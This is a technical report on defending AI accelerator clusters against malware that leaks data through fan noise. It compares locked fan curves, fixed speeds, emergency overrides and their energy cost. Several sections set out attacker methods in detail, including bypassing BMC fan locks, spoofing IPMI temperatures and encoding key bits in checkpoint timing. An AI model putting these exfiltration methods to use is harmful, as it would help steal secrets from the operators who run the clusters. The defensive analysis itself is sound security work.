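A "yes" entry means that the fan holds its setting, but malware may still be able to change it. Dell's options survive restarts and firmware updates, but an administrator, or an attacker with the same access, can change them through a web page, the server's startup menu or a command-line tool.

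### Fans that the setting misses

Fixed-speed settings most often miss the fans in power supplies. The internal controllers that usually keep malware from commanding these fans also prevent the operator from fixing their speed. Shabbir and colleagues state that Dell's settings do not affect fans in power supplies or on expansion cards. In Lenovo's eight-GPU server, a setting limited to the chassis fans would leave more than a quarter of the rotors free to vary in speed. Supermicro's fan modes do include the power supply fans.

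Malware could still send data through a power supply fan that responds to heat or electrical load, because it can change both by varying the processors' workload. An operator can prevent this only by using power supplies whose fans also run at a fixed speed, or by mounting the supplies out of a receiver's range.

Expansion cards with their own fans may take commands by a different route. In tests, Li and colleagues' malware controlled fans using NVIDIA's driver tool for graphics cards and an IPMI program for cloud servers. A lock in the BMC would stop the IPMI commands but not those sent through the graphics driver. This matters mainly for workstations and for servers that use ordinary graphics cards, because most GPUs in accelerator servers have no fans of their own.

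Network switches usually have their own firmware and fan controls, so a switch in the same rack needs a separate setting. Otherwise, malware that infects the switch could use its fans to transmit even if every server's fan speed is locked. The same applies to storage units and any other equipment with its own cooling.

### Can malware get around the lock?

Guri and colleagues accept that regulating fan speed in software can prevent malware from encoding data, but warn that low-level malware can bypass it. Their example is a device driver, which runs on the same computer as the malware. An attacker who takes over the operating system can disable the driver or send commands directly to the fan controller. This objection is convincing for a desktop PC.

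A server can avoid the problem because its BMC is a separate computer, but only if the BMC refuses fan commands from the server. Many BMCs accept them. Supermicro's IPMICFG tool, for example, runs on the server's own operating system and can configure the BMC, including its user accounts. According to a Supermicro support answer, a single IPMICFG command switches the fans between Standard, Full and Optimal modes. Malware with administrator rights might be able to do the same. On at least one Supermicro board, Full is also the mode in which IPMI commands can set the speed of each fan zone. If an operator of such a board chose Full to hold the fans constant but left those commands available, the malware could vary the fan speeds without having to change the mode.

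Manufacturers can block manual fan commands. On a support forum, Intel's staff told a user that IPMI could not control the fans on an older server board, the S1200BTL, because the BMC sets their speed according to cooling needs. In January 2020 a Dell owner complained that newer BMC firmware no longer accepted manual fan commands, and restored manual control by installing an older version. That suggests a lock also has to prevent firmware downgrades. Refusing commands locks the fan curve but does not fix the speed.

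All of this depends on the attacker not controlling the BMC. Malware on the BMC could rewrite the fan configuration, send its own duty cycles and report false tachometer readings to hide the changes. On OpenBMC it might not need to edit the fan rules, because the controller reloads its configuration when another program on the BMC signals a change of thermal mode. The operator therefore needs to isolate the BMC's management network, block configuration changes from the server's operating system and accept only signed firmware. If an attacker might get past those protections, only a hardwired signal prevents them from changing the fan speed.

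Li and colleagues agree that completely locking the fan control interface would stop SpiralSpy from transmitting, but argue that it would cause irritating noise or extra power use, and would disrupt software that relies on fine control of the fans.

The noise and power objections apply only when the operator holds the fan speed constant. With a locked fan curve, the fans use no more power than under automatic control. Noise matters less in a machine hall than beside a desk. The extra power use is harder to dismiss, since an accelerator server has dozens of powerful rotors that run all day.

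The objection about software is weak for accelerator clusters. Li and colleagues are referring to the tuning tools that hardware makers supply, which let a user trade noise against performance on a PC. In an accelerator server, the BMC manages the shared fans, so a training program has little reason to set their speed. Diagnostic tests sometimes need to, but staff can run those through the BMC during planned maintenance. A lock could also make malware easier to detect. Li and colleagues note that security software has difficulty distinguishing SpiralSpy's commands from those of legitimate fan tools, but on a server where no legitimate program changes the fan speed, any attempt to change it is suspicious.

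## Why a locked fan curve still follows the workload

Locking the fan curve stops malware from controlling the fans directly, but malware can still heat the chips. A program that computes hard for a minute and then rests for a minute makes the temperature rise and fall, and the firmware changes the fan speed in response. This indirect channel is roughly estimated to carry about 30 bits an hour. Guri and colleagues reached 900 bits an hour in 2016 by controlling a fan directly, but the slower rate is still enough to leak a 256-bit key overnight.

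### From computing to fan speed

A processor draws more power when it is busy, and almost all of that power turns into heat. The heat spreads from the chip into its heat sink, and the BMC speeds up the fans as the temperature rises. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) describes the processor's temperature as the dominant factor in a PC's fan speed.

Malware needs fewer privileges to heat a chip than to control a fan directly, because any program can run calculations. In Guri's tests, a program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one's hardware) warmed a neighbouring PC by 3 °C, even though it could use only half of the host PC's logical processors. A program running directly on the hardware warmed the neighbouring PC by 4 °C.

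The slowest steps between a change in workload and a change in fan speed come after the chip heats up. In *Global Fan Speed Control Considering Non-Ideal Temperature Measurements in Enterprise Servers*, Kim, Sabry and colleagues model a processor whose chip has a thermal time constant of 0.1 seconds, meaning it completes 63% of a temperature change in that time. The heat sink's time constant is 60 seconds at full airflow, and their formula implies about 90 seconds at 2,000 rpm, because slower air removes heat less quickly. In the server they measured, sensor readings also reached the firmware about 10 seconds late, and the sensors reported only whole degrees.

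Chip temperature can carry data much faster than that. In *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015), one program heats a processor core while another reads the temperature of its own core, with an error rate of about 10% at half a second per bit. The heat sink and the firmware, rather than the chip, therefore limit how fast malware can send data through a locked fan curve.

### Fan noise as a measure of server power

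The best evidence that fan noise follows a server's workload comes from research on a different threat. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies data centres in which several companies house their own servers and share a power supply. Operators commonly sell about 120% of their power capacity, because tenants rarely reach their peaks together. A malicious tenant could overload the supply by raising its own power use when the others' is high. To find those moments, it could put microphones on its own racks and listen to its neighbours' fans.

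The team first recorded four Dell PowerEdge servers in a quiet laboratory at 22 °C. Each server had seven fans, which the firmware controlled individually. As the researchers varied the processors' load, the average fan speed closely followed the servers' power. No single tone dominated, because the fans ran at different speeds, so the team measured the total energy of the recorded sound over ten-second windows. They held each power level for 20 minutes and fitted a curve to the results:

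noise energy ≈ 10⁻²³ × (server power in watts)^6.8

A 10% increase in power therefore almost doubles the noise energy (1.1^6.8 ≈ 1.9), and an increase from 560 to 800 watts multiplies it by about 11.

The fan laws predict an exponent of five if fan speed rises in proportion to the heat the air must remove. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker noise sources, such as capacitors. The fan curve is another possible cause, since firmware doesn't have to raise fan speed in exact proportion to power.

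The fans responded about 60 seconds after the servers' power jumped from 230 to 845 watts. This lag includes the time it took for the temperature to build up and for the fans to react. Islam and colleagues expect shorter lags in practice because power usually varies less. But they also note that a larger jump heats the chips faster, so a smaller one might not speed up the fans any sooner.

Noise followed power on both the Dell and the Supermicro servers, but firmware also affects the shape of the response. After a sudden jump in power, the Dell fans overshot to a very high speed and then settled, which produced a spike in the noise. The two Supermicro servers, which shared a chassis, showed no spike. Their fans sped up moderately at first, and sped up further only when the higher power lasted.

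### Listening in a data hall

Air conditioning hid the signal when the team moved to their university's data hall. They ran a rack of 20 Dell servers at 2.8 and 4 kilowatts, and the recorded noise energy was nearly the same at both levels. The air conditioner's large fans turn slowly, so most of their noise is low-pitched. Filtering out everything below 200 Hz raised the ratio between the two noise levels to about 1.7. The laboratory formula predicts a ratio of 11 for the same proportional increase in power, so the filter recovered a usable signal but left a lot of background noise.

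Islam and colleagues then tested the whole attack with four microphones and three other tenants. One tenant was the real rack, and the other two were loudspeakers playing server recordings. An algorithm split the mixed sound into a few groups of sources so the nearest rack did not drown out the rest. The attacker raised its power when the combined estimate was high.

To get statistics for a year, the team cut 24 hours of microphone recordings into half-hour pieces and shuffled them. Opportunities for a successful attack existed 6.7% of the time. The attacker caught 54% of them, and 48% of its attacks succeeded. It attacked a little over 7% of the time, and attacking at random moments for the same share of the time would have caught only about 7% of the opportunities.

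The experiment tested a side channel, in which the tenants were not trying to send anything. It showed that a microphone can pick up information about workload from automatically controlled fans, even in a noisy hall. The team measured no bit rate or bit error rate, so the results do not show how fast malware could send data this way. The reported range is also limited, at a few metres to a little over ten.

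Islam and colleagues considered running the fans constantly at maximum speed, which would break the link between noise and power. They rejected it because it would waste a great deal of energy, and because the operator of a shared data centre does not control its tenants' servers. The objection about control does not apply to a company that runs its own AI cluster. The energy objection is weaker for a constant speed below the maximum, which would also break the link.

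Karimi and Arab (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, reused the recordings from this research to estimate power directly. They divided the servers' power range into four equal classes and trained a small neural network to recognise the class from 20 seconds of sound. The network correctly classified 97% of test samples in the quiet recording and 85% in the recording with air-conditioner noise.

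Those figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Karimi and Arab chose 30% of the samples at random for testing and trained on the rest. Power often changes little in 20 seconds, so many test samples would have had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. Still, the result suggests that a receiver can distinguish more than two power levels. If a sender could use four levels reliably, each level sent would convey 2 bits instead of 1.

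### A rough rate for a deliberate sender

Suppose that malware gives each bit a two-minute slot. For a 1, it runs the processor at full load for one minute and then lets it cool for one minute. For a 0, it leaves the processor idle for the whole slot. The rate is:

bits per hour = 3,600 ÷ (heating time + cooling time in seconds)

If each bit takes two 60-second periods, malware can send 30 bits an hour, and a 256-bit key takes about 8.5 hours. These figures are estimates, not measurements.

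A first-order thermal model shows why a minute is a reasonable choice. In this model, the heat sink moves towards its final temperature at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. After *t* seconds, the fraction of the change still to come is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the time constant. If malware alternates between full load and idle, spending *t* seconds on each, the temperature eventually swings by this fraction of the full difference between hot and idle:

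swing = (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) ÷ (1 + e^(−*t*/τ))

The processor that Kim and colleagues model draws 96 watts when idle and 160 watts at most. At full airflow, their figures imply a full difference of about 11 °C in the heat sink. With τ = 60 seconds, the model gives:

| Heating and cooling time (each) | Swing | Temperature change | Bits per hour | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% | 0.9 °C | 180 | 1.4 hours |
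| 30 seconds | 24% | 2.7 °C | 60 | 4.3 hours |
| 1 minute | 46% | 5.1 °C | 30 | 8.5 hours |
| 2 minutes | 76% | 8.4 °C | 15 | 17 hours |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 10.9 °C | 6 | 43 hours |

At 10 seconds, the swing is smaller than the sensor's 1 °C resolution, so the firmware might not react at all. At one minute, it is about five times that resolution. The 10-second delay in the readings does not lower the rate, because it delays every bit equally.

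Earlier research on heat as a carrier gives similar or lower rates. *Estimating the Capacity of Temperature-based Covert Channels*, by Zander, Branch and Armitage, studied a sender that varies a computer's processor load while a receiver on the network measures tiny temperature-driven changes in the computer's clock. It estimated upper limits of 10.8 to 21.1 bits an hour for two PCs. The heat had to warm the inside of the case as well as the processor, which takes longer than warming a heat sink. In a later journal version, *Capacity of Temperature-Based covert channels*, the limit fell from 20.5 to 10.3 bits an hour with more noise or better cooling.

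The rate for an accelerator server could be well above 30 bits an hour. A GPU rated at 1,100 watts can change its power by several hundred watts, so even a 10-second burst might move its temperature by several degrees. Part of the temperature change also happens much faster than the heat-sink model predicts. Guri saw a PC processor's internal sensors jump by about 20 °C almost immediately under full load, while a sensor on the motherboard took 30 minutes to rise by 10 °C. Fans that follow the chip's sensor can therefore react much sooner than fans that follow a sensor on the board.

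The firmware's update interval matters for the same reason. Kim and colleagues assume a server adjusts its fans every 30 seconds, while OpenBMC's controller reads temperatures every second. An attacker could also split a key among several infected servers. Ten servers, each sending 30 bits an hour, could send the key in under an hour if the receiver could tell their fans apart.

### Flattening the curve

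An operator can design the locked curve so that fan speed follows the workload less closely. Most ways of doing this slow the channel without closing it, and they let the chips run hotter after a sudden increase in load.

Coarse speed steps are the least useful change. If the fans have only a few permitted speeds, small changes in temperature usually have no effect, but malware can hold the chip just below a threshold with a moderate load, then add a little more to push it over. The resulting change in fan speed is large and therefore easier to detect than a small one. A 600 rpm step shifts the main tone of a seven-bladed fan by 70 Hz. The operator also has to accept either fans that run faster than necessary or chips that run hotter when the temperature is between thresholds.

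Hysteresis, which sets a higher temperature for speeding the fan up than for slowing it down, makes it harder for malware to signal. In *Leakage and Temperature Aware Server Control for Improving Energy Efficiency*, Zapater, Ayala and colleagues (2013) tested a controller that left fan speed unchanged between 65 and 75 °C. Malware would have to move the temperature across that whole 10 °C band to send a signal. According to the thermal model, the processor with an 11 °C range would take about 3 minutes to heat across the band and another 3 to cool, which allows 10 bits an hour. For a chip with a 20 °C range, the model gives 27 bits an hour, so hysteresis would offer almost no protection.

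A hysteresis band wider than the chip's whole temperature range would stop the workload from changing the fan speed, but the chip would then need enough thermal headroom to swing through that range without extra cooling. Hysteresis can also fail to keep the fans steady. Kim and colleagues measured a server with this kind of control and found that its fan speed oscillated under a constant load, because the temperature readings arrived late and in whole degrees.

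Limiting how often the fans may change speed sets a clearer maximum rate for simple on-off signalling. A second controller from Zapater and colleagues allowed no change for one minute after each adjustment, which permits up to 60 changes an hour. A ten-minute wait would permit 6, so sending a 256-bit key at one bit per change would take about 43 hours. But a heat sink can warm up almost completely in five minutes, so a chip might overheat before the fans could respond. That would trigger the emergency override, which malware could use as a signal.

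The operator can avoid the overheating by letting the fans speed up at once but slow down only after, say, 30 minutes. This reduces on-off signalling to about 2 bits an hour, but the fans use extra power after every burst of work. Malware can also encode data in the timing of each burst. If it waits a whole number of minutes, from 0 to 29, between the fans slowing down and the next burst, the 30 possible delays convey 4.9 bits per burst. The average cycle lasts about 45 minutes, so the rate is about 6.5 bits an hour.

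That second controller also followed processor load instead of temperature. It checked the load every second and could change the fan speed before the chips warmed up. This saved energy in the tests, but it is a poor choice for security because it removes the thermal delay that slows malware down.

Long averaging weakens fast signals the most. If the firmware smooths the temperature with a time constant of 30 minutes, only about 1% of a one-minute swing remains. The 5.1 °C change in the table shrinks to about 0.05 °C, too small to alter the fan speed noticeably. To produce the same relative swing as before, malware would have to heat the chip for 30 minutes and then let it cool for another 30. At that rate of one bit an hour, sending a 256-bit key would take almost 11 days.

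If fans respond this slowly, the server does not need them to follow temperature to avoid overheating. In tests by Zapater and colleagues, a processor under full load reached a steady temperature in 5 minutes with its fans at 4,200 rpm, and in 15 minutes at 1,800 rpm. If fans take half an hour to respond, their starting speed must keep a fully loaded chip safe for that long. By then the temperature has stopped rising, so the same speed could cool the chip indefinitely. Varying the speed might still save energy or keep the chip cooler.

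If a fan curve follows only the temperature of the incoming air, a server's workload no longer directly controls its own fans. The workload can then affect fan speed only through the air in the room, when hot exhaust from one server warms the air that enters another. Islam and colleagues cite about 100 seconds for heat to travel between servers this way, and note that modern halls increasingly separate hot air from cold, which can remove the effect. Guri measured 1 to 8 bits an hour between desktop PCs up to 40 cm apart, using temperature sensors as the receiver. Malware that controlled many servers could warm a hall more than one machine could, but the air conditioning would counteract the warming.

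With inlet-only control, the fans must always run fast enough for full load, because the firmware doesn't adjust for how hard the chips are working. Fan speed is therefore almost constant in a hall with steady air temperature, though it can still rise if the air conditioning fails. The operator also has to disable other rules that respond to load. For example, Dell offers an exhaust temperature limit that the server maintains by changing fan speed. Exhaust temperature depends on how much power the server draws, so this option would make fan speed follow the workload again.

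A high minimum speed can have a similar effect. In the server that Zapater and colleagues tested, the manufacturer's default kept the fans close to 3,300 rpm throughout four 80-minute workloads, with no recorded changes of speed. The processor never exceeded 62 °C, while the two experimental controllers let it reach 69 to 77 °C. The tests took place in air at 24 °C, and in a hotter room the processor might reach the part of the curve where fan speed starts to rise.

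### Steady training loads

A cluster that trains a large model can run near full power for weeks, so its fans may settle at an almost constant speed under a locked curve. Because malware can add little heat to a busy GPU, it would have to send data by reducing the GPU's heat output, which means slowing or pausing the training job.

Pausing the job wastes a lot of computing time and is easy to notice. If a 1 is a one-minute pause in a two-minute slot and half the bits are 1s, the job stops for a quarter of the time. In most large training runs, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so a pause on one server makes all the others wait. That would slow the fans across the whole cluster, which gives a microphone a much stronger signal but also makes the attack hard to miss.

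Malware might not need to stop the job completely, and a smaller slowdown would be less obvious. If the formula from the Dell servers held for a training cluster, a 10% cut in power would roughly halve the fans' noise energy. This is only an indication, because the formula comes from servers without GPUs.

Training does not load the chips perfectly evenly either. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training power as a regular cycle with lower-power phases. When the cycle is fast, the heat sink smooths out most of this variation. In the thermal model, alternating one second of work with one second of rest makes the temperature swing by less than 1% of its full range. The same paper models the power used to answer users' requests as irregular broadband noise, because the mix of requests changes at every step. Slower changes in user demand would affect fan speed more.

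Longer pauses do affect fan speed. Training jobs stop or slow down to save checkpoints (copies of the model's state from which a job can restart), and they stop after hardware faults. A five-second pause would cool the heat sink by about 8% of its temperature range, and a one-minute pause by 63%. These interruptions add errors to a covert message, but few one-minute bits would contain one, so a receiver could correct many of the errors if the sender added redundant data.

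Malware can also hide its signal in the timing of a job's normal pauses. Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every hour and pauses long enough for the fans to slow. Malware that shifted each checkpoint to one of 16 possible minutes would send 4 bits an hour, so a 256-bit key would take 64 hours. The total amount of computing would hardly change, so an operator who looked only at average utilisation would see nothing unusual. Malware could also imitate faults, although frequent faults would prompt an investigation.

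Even without malware, an observer outside the cluster could learn when a training run starts and stops, and perhaps how often it fails, just by listening to fans on a locked curve.

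## Choosing a fixed speed that keeps accelerators cool

A fixed fan speed must be high enough to cool the server in the worst conditions it will face, because the fans cannot speed up. For NVIDIA's DGX B300, a rough calculation gives a fan duty cycle of about 83% at sea level and 96% at an altitude of 1,500 metres. If the speed is too low, the chips slow down to avoid overheating.

The worst case combines every chip running at its maximum rated power with the warmest air the hall can supply, a failed fan, dusty filters and thin air at altitude. A typical training job may draw less power, but malware can run whatever program produces the most heat.

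### The heat balance

The air in an air-cooled server has to carry away the heat from almost all the power the server draws. The airflow needed is:

airflow = heat ÷ (air density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Airflow is in cubic metres per second, heat in watts and density in kilograms per cubic metre. The specific heat of air is about 1,006 joules per kilogram per degree, and the temperature rise is how much warmer the air is when it leaves the server than when it enters.

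The DGX B300 makes a good reference server because NVIDIA publishes the figures needed. Besides its power of 14.5 kilowatts and its airflow of 1,500 cubic feet per minute (0.708 cubic metres per second) at a 70% duty cycle, they include a range of 10 to 30 °C for the incoming air. At 30 °C and sea level, air has a density of about 1.16 kilograms per cubic metre, so the temperature rise at full load is:

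14,500 ÷ (1.16 × 1,006 × 0.708) ≈ 17.5 °C

Air that enters at 30 °C therefore leaves at about 47.5 °C. Some data centres allow a smaller rise. The README in Chiu's *Set failsafePwm by pid configuration*, a change to OpenBMC's fan controller, gives a limit of 15 °C. The DGX B300 would need about 1,750 cubic feet of air per minute to meet that limit, which corresponds to a duty cycle of about 82%.

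A datasheet from the supplier AMAX (2025) lists 35 °C as the warmest air the server can take, but NVIDIA's manual lists 30 °C. The lower figure is safer to design for.

### Adding the margins

NVIDIA does not state whether a 70% duty cycle is enough for full load in 30 °C air. Even if it is enough at sea level with clean filters and every fan working, the operator has to add a margin for each condition that could reduce cooling, such as higher altitude, clogged filters or a failed fan.

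A fixed fan speed has to be high enough to cool the server even after a fan fails, because the remaining fans cannot speed up to compensate as they can under automatic control. In Lenovo's server with eight B300 GPUs, the front and rear banks each have N+1 redundancy, which means that each can lose one fan and still cool its components. To allow for that loss, each of the fifteen rear fans must run 15/14 = 1.07 times as fast as it would need to with all fans working, and each of the six front fans must run 6/5 = 1.2 times as fast. Both figures are a little low because some air leaks backwards through a stopped fan.

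Lenovo's *Thermal rules* allow a storage server with 24 large drives to run at an air temperature of up to 40 °C with all fans working, but only 30 °C with one failed. Oracle's *Replacing a Fan Module* gives technicians 25 seconds to swap one of the three fan modules in a GPU server before the server might shut down, which is even less time than NVIDIA allows.

Dust on a filter restricts airflow, so the same fan speed moves less air. The loss depends on the filter and how often staff clean it. An allowance of 10% is an assumption, which an operator can replace with the loss measured just before a filter change.

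**Altitude.** Air at 1,500 metres is about 14% less dense than at sea level, so fans have to move about 16% more of it by volume to carry the same heat. Without that increase, the air passing through a DGX B300 would warm by about 20 °C instead of 17.5 °C. Makers usually lower the permitted air temperature to compensate. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for its B300 server reduce the 35 °C limit by 1 °C for every 300 metres above 900 metres, to 33 °C at 1,500 metres.

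If airflow is proportional to duty cycle, and the DGX B300 loses as much from one failed fan as Lenovo's rear bank does, the margins add up as follows:

| Conditions at full load in 30 °C air | Factor | Duty cycle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, clean filters, all fans working | – | 70% |
| As above, with one fan failed | 1.07 | 75% |
| As above, with dusty filters | 1.10 | 83% |
| As above, at 1,500 metres | 1.16 | 96% |

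At 83% fan speed, the server moves about 1,770 cubic feet of air per minute when its filters are clean and all its fans are working. By the fan laws, this takes over 60% more fan power than running at 70%.

Warmer incoming air requires even faster fans. The difference between a chip's temperature and that of the incoming air is very roughly inversely proportional to airflow. *Working with GPUs* (2026), an engineer's blog post, gives a limit of 87 °C for the chips in a server with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. With that limit, a chip can be 57 °C warmer than air at 30 °C but only 52 °C warmer than air at 35 °C. At 35 °C the fans therefore have to move about 10% more air, which raises the duty cycle to about 90% at sea level. At 1,500 metres the required duty cycle is 105%, so even full speed would not be enough.

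An operator can also make the worst case milder by cleaning filters more often, keeping the hall cooler, and limiting the GPUs' power after a fault. According to NVIDIA's manual, the older DGX B200 already lowers the maximum power per GPU from 1,000 to 800 watts when two of its six power supplies lose their input. A similar rule for fan failures would let the operator set the fixed speed without a margin for a failed fan, but the GPUs would run more slowly until somebody replaced the fan.

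### When the fans run too slowly

Suppose a GPU under full load reaches 75 °C in 30 °C air with the fans at a 70% duty cycle, a difference of 45 °C. At 60% the difference grows to about 52 °C, and at 50% to 63 °C, which would put the chip at 93 °C. These estimates overstate the change somewhat, because part of the difference arises inside the chip and heat sink, where airflow has no effect.

The chip would not normally stay at 93 °C, because as it nears its limit it lowers its clock frequency (thermal throttling), which reduces its power and therefore its heat. In a synchronous training job, one throttled chip can delay all the others.

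GPUs can lose speed well below their formal limit. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe a system that Amazon uses to find slow machines in training clusters with thousands of GPUs. They list the temperatures and clock frequencies of four GPUs:

| GPU temperature | Clock frequency | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 1.93 GHz | – |
| 60 °C | 1.93 GHz | – |
| 69 °C | 1.78 GHz | 8% |
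| 77 °C | 1.38 GHz | 28% |

Some of the difference may come from variation among the four chips. Still, the pattern suggests that a fixed speed that barely keeps GPUs below 87 °C could greatly reduce performance.

The average air temperature also hides hot spots. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured a cluster of 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs in four servers with front-to-back airflow. The GPUs at the rear, which receive air already warmed by the front ones, ran up to 27% hotter and throttled more. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) found that in a server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, the hottest GPU was about 16% hotter than the coolest, and the fastest had a clock frequency about 6% higher than the slowest. The slowest GPU was only the second hottest, so temperature did not fully explain the differences in speed. An operator therefore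 has to choose a fan speed that suits the worst-placed GPU, and check clock frequencies as well as temperatures.

Ordinary use may not reveal that the fans are too slow. *Working with GPUs* describes servers whose eight H100 GPUs showed no abnormal readings in normal use but exceeded 87 °C in a stress test. Switching the fans from the automatic "Optimal" mode to full speed kept every GPU within its limit. The cause was a recent BMC firmware upgrade, which changed the method of fan control but kept the old fan curve data. Clearing that data fixed the problem without having to run the fans at full speed. An operator who fixes fan speeds faces the same risk and should repeat the stress test after every BMC update.

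A useful test would run the GPUs at maximum power and the proposed fan speed, with one fan disconnected. The hall will probably be cooler than in the worst case, so the operator can add the difference in air temperature to the measured chip temperatures. If the hottest GPU reaches 62 °C in 22 °C air, it would reach about 70 °C in 30 °C air. The test also has to be long enough, because Liu and colleagues found that short tests miss cooling faults that appear in long training runs. They found that one to two hours is enough to detect persistent slowdowns.

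### The emergency override

Even a well-chosen fixed speed can be too low if the air conditioning fails or several fans stop. The emergency override covers these cases. By default, OpenBMC's failsafe mode starts when a fan's reading doesn't arrive within two seconds, according to its configuration guide. The project's change log also lists an option to start it when a temperature crosses the "upper non-critical" (UNC) warning threshold. If nobody has configured a failsafe duty cycle, Chiu's change sets it to 100%.

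Removing the override would keep the fan speed constant in every situation, but it would put hardware at risk. GPUs can protect themselves by throttling, but other parts, such as network adapters and memory modules, may have less protection. The last defence is a shutdown, which protects the hardware but stops the job. Lenovo's SR650a V4 server, for example, turns itself off when the surrounding air is above 45 °C.

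If the override is kept, malware that can overheat a chip could send a signal by making the fans jump to full speed. On the reference server, a jump from 83% to 100% makes the fans about 4 dB louder and raises their pitch by about 20%, which a microphone could easily pick up.

A generous fixed speed makes it difficult for malware to heat a GPU to the override threshold. Suppose the speed keeps a fully loaded GPU at 80 °C in the worst case, 50 °C above the incoming air. On an ordinary day, with clean filters, all fans working and air at 22 °C, the same GPU would reach only about 64 °C, 42 °C above the air. Malware could run it at maximum power indefinitely without reaching an override threshold of, say, 85 °C. The malware would have to wait for a hot day or a fault, or raise the GPU's power limit.

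If the fixed speed leaves little margin, malware can send data slowly by heating the accelerators until the fans jump to full speed. With five minutes of heating and five of cooling per bit, it can send 6 bits an hour, the same as through a locked fan curve with that timing. A 256-bit key would take about 43 hours, and the fans would jump to full speed about 128 times if half the bits are 1s. Staff should notice long before the end. On Cisco's server with eight B300 GPUs, for example, the BMC displays fan speeds and throttling indicators and logs thermal events.

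A false temperature reading would trigger the override faster. OpenBMC's fan controller can accept temperatures from software on the server through IPMI. Malware with the necessary privileges could report an overheated chip, wait for the fans to speed up, then report a normal temperature. No heat sink has to warm up or cool down, so sending a bit might take only ten seconds, and a 256-bit key about 43 minutes. To prevent this, the override should use only sensors that the BMC reads directly.

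The operator can also remove triggers that the fixed speed makes unnecessary. For example, a speed that already allows for one failed fan does not have to rise when a fan fails. A developer made a similar change in OpenBMC's *configurations*, adjusting the fan table of the Yosemite 4 server so that a missing or very high ambient temperature reading no longer triggers failsafe mode. Triggers based on the temperatures of the GPUs and other critical parts should stay.

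### Latching the fans at full speed

A compromise is to let the override raise the fans to full speed and keep them there until an operator investigates and resets them. This gives the hardware all the available cooling and limits malware to one speed increase per reset.

One jump can still carry several bits, because malware can choose when to cause it. If a listener can time the jump to the nearest minute, a day offers 1,440 possible times, plus the option of no jump at all:

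log₂ 1,441 ≈ 10.5 bits

If the operator resets the server once a day, leaking a 256-bit key takes 25 days and causes 25 unexplained alarms. Resetting less often slows the leak further, because a single jump in 30 days carries only about 15.4 bits.

A latch on each server is not enough by itself, because malware may control many servers. If the listener can tell the servers apart, 25 servers that each trigger the override once in a day can send the whole key that day. If the servers all sound alike, the listener learns only the times of the jumps in fan speed, and the malware would need about 40 servers. After the first few unexplained alarms, the operator would have to stop the affected jobs or run all the fans in the hall at full speed to prevent further jumps.

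A single latch also has to cover all of a server's fans. If the front and rear banks latch separately, malware can send two signals by heating the processors at one time and the GPUs at another. The latched state must survive restarts, and only a physical button or the isolated management network may reset it.

OpenBMC has part of what a latch needs. Rudolph added an option that sets the fans to their failsafe duty cycle when the fan-control program stops and keeps them there while the program is off or the system reboots. The option does not cover a crash of the program, and a high temperature does not trigger it. A security latch would need to set and hold the fans the same way when a temperature alarm occurs.

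An operator who already runs the fans at 100% doesn't need a latch, because the override can't raise the speed any further. At high altitude, where the calculation gives 96%, rounding up to 100% uses little extra power and removes this leak entirely, but the feedback loop can then no longer correct for drift.

### One speed for the fleet or several

The simplest policy is one duty cycle for every server, but it must be high enough for the most demanding model. Chiu gives the example of two GPU cards, one needing a failsafe duty cycle of 80% and the other 60%, where using a single high value for both would waste power and make unnecessary noise. A single fixed speed has the same drawbacks permanently, whereas failsafe mode is rare.

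The same duty cycle also produces different airflow on different machines. The version of the DGX B300 with built-in power supplies moves 1,500 cubic feet per minute at 70%, while the version that draws direct current from the rack moves 1,350. The difference is probably air that passes through the power supplies. The DGX B200 produces 14.3 kilowatts of heat, slightly less than the B300, but NVIDIA lists it with slightly more airflow, at 1,550 cubic feet per minute, and a higher air temperature limit of 35 °C.

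The right fixed speed can depend on the installed parts, even within one server model. For an air-cooled GPU server with high-power processors, Lenovo's *Thermal rules* set the air temperature limit at 30 °C with smaller memory modules and 25 °C with larger ones. The operator should therefore choose a speed for each model and configuration. Using different speeds weakens security only slightly, because an eavesdropper might learn from the constant tones which models are in the hall, but malware cannot use those tones to send anything.

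Lowering the fixed fan speed in winter can save energy if the hall is cooler then, but not if air conditioning keeps it at the same temperature all year. If the incoming air never exceeds 20 °C in winter, a chip with an 87 °C limit can be 67 °C warmer than the air instead of 57 °C. The chip then needs about 15% less airflow, and the reference server's fan duty cycle falls from 83% to about 70%.

The date of each change should be set by a calendar or an operator. If the firmware switched speeds when it measured cooler air, it would be following a two-step fan curve, and malware could influence the switch by warming the hall. Malware cannot influence the timing of two scheduled changes a year, but the operator must know the warmest air each season can bring and leave the override in place in case that estimate is too low.

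## The extra fan energy

Running fans at a safe fixed speed adds roughly 7 to 10% to the power use of a busy air-cooled accelerator server, and proportionally more if the server often idles. For 10,000 accelerators, that is an extra 1 to 2 megawatts. The electricity costs around a million dollars a year, which is little compared with the price of the accelerators. But at a site with a fixed power supply, the extra fan power could mean running several hundred fewer accelerators.

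### Measured fan power

Few researchers measure fan power separately in accelerator servers. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) did so in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*. They used the built-in sensors of a cluster whose servers each hold eight NVIDIA A40 or A100 GPUs, and found that fans took 6% of server power under a mix of jobs. Those GPUs draw at most 300 or 400 watts each, so the share may be higher in servers with chips that draw more power.

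*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, one air-cooled with eight fans and the other liquid-cooled with four. While fine-tuning language models, the air-cooled server drew 1.1 to 1.2 kilowatts more. About 0.16 kilowatts of that gap came from its GPUs, which ran hotter. The remaining 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts, or 14 to 17% of the server's power, is a rough estimate of the extra fan power.

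The estimate is rough because the servers had different main processors and the liquid-cooled one still needed some airflow. When both servers trained a vision-language model called X-CLIP, the gap shrank to 85 watts. Latif and colleagues attribute small gaps to fans that slow down under light load, but that cannot fully explain this one, because the GPUs drew almost as much power, and so produced almost as much heat, as in the language-model tests. The different processors are probably part of the explanation.

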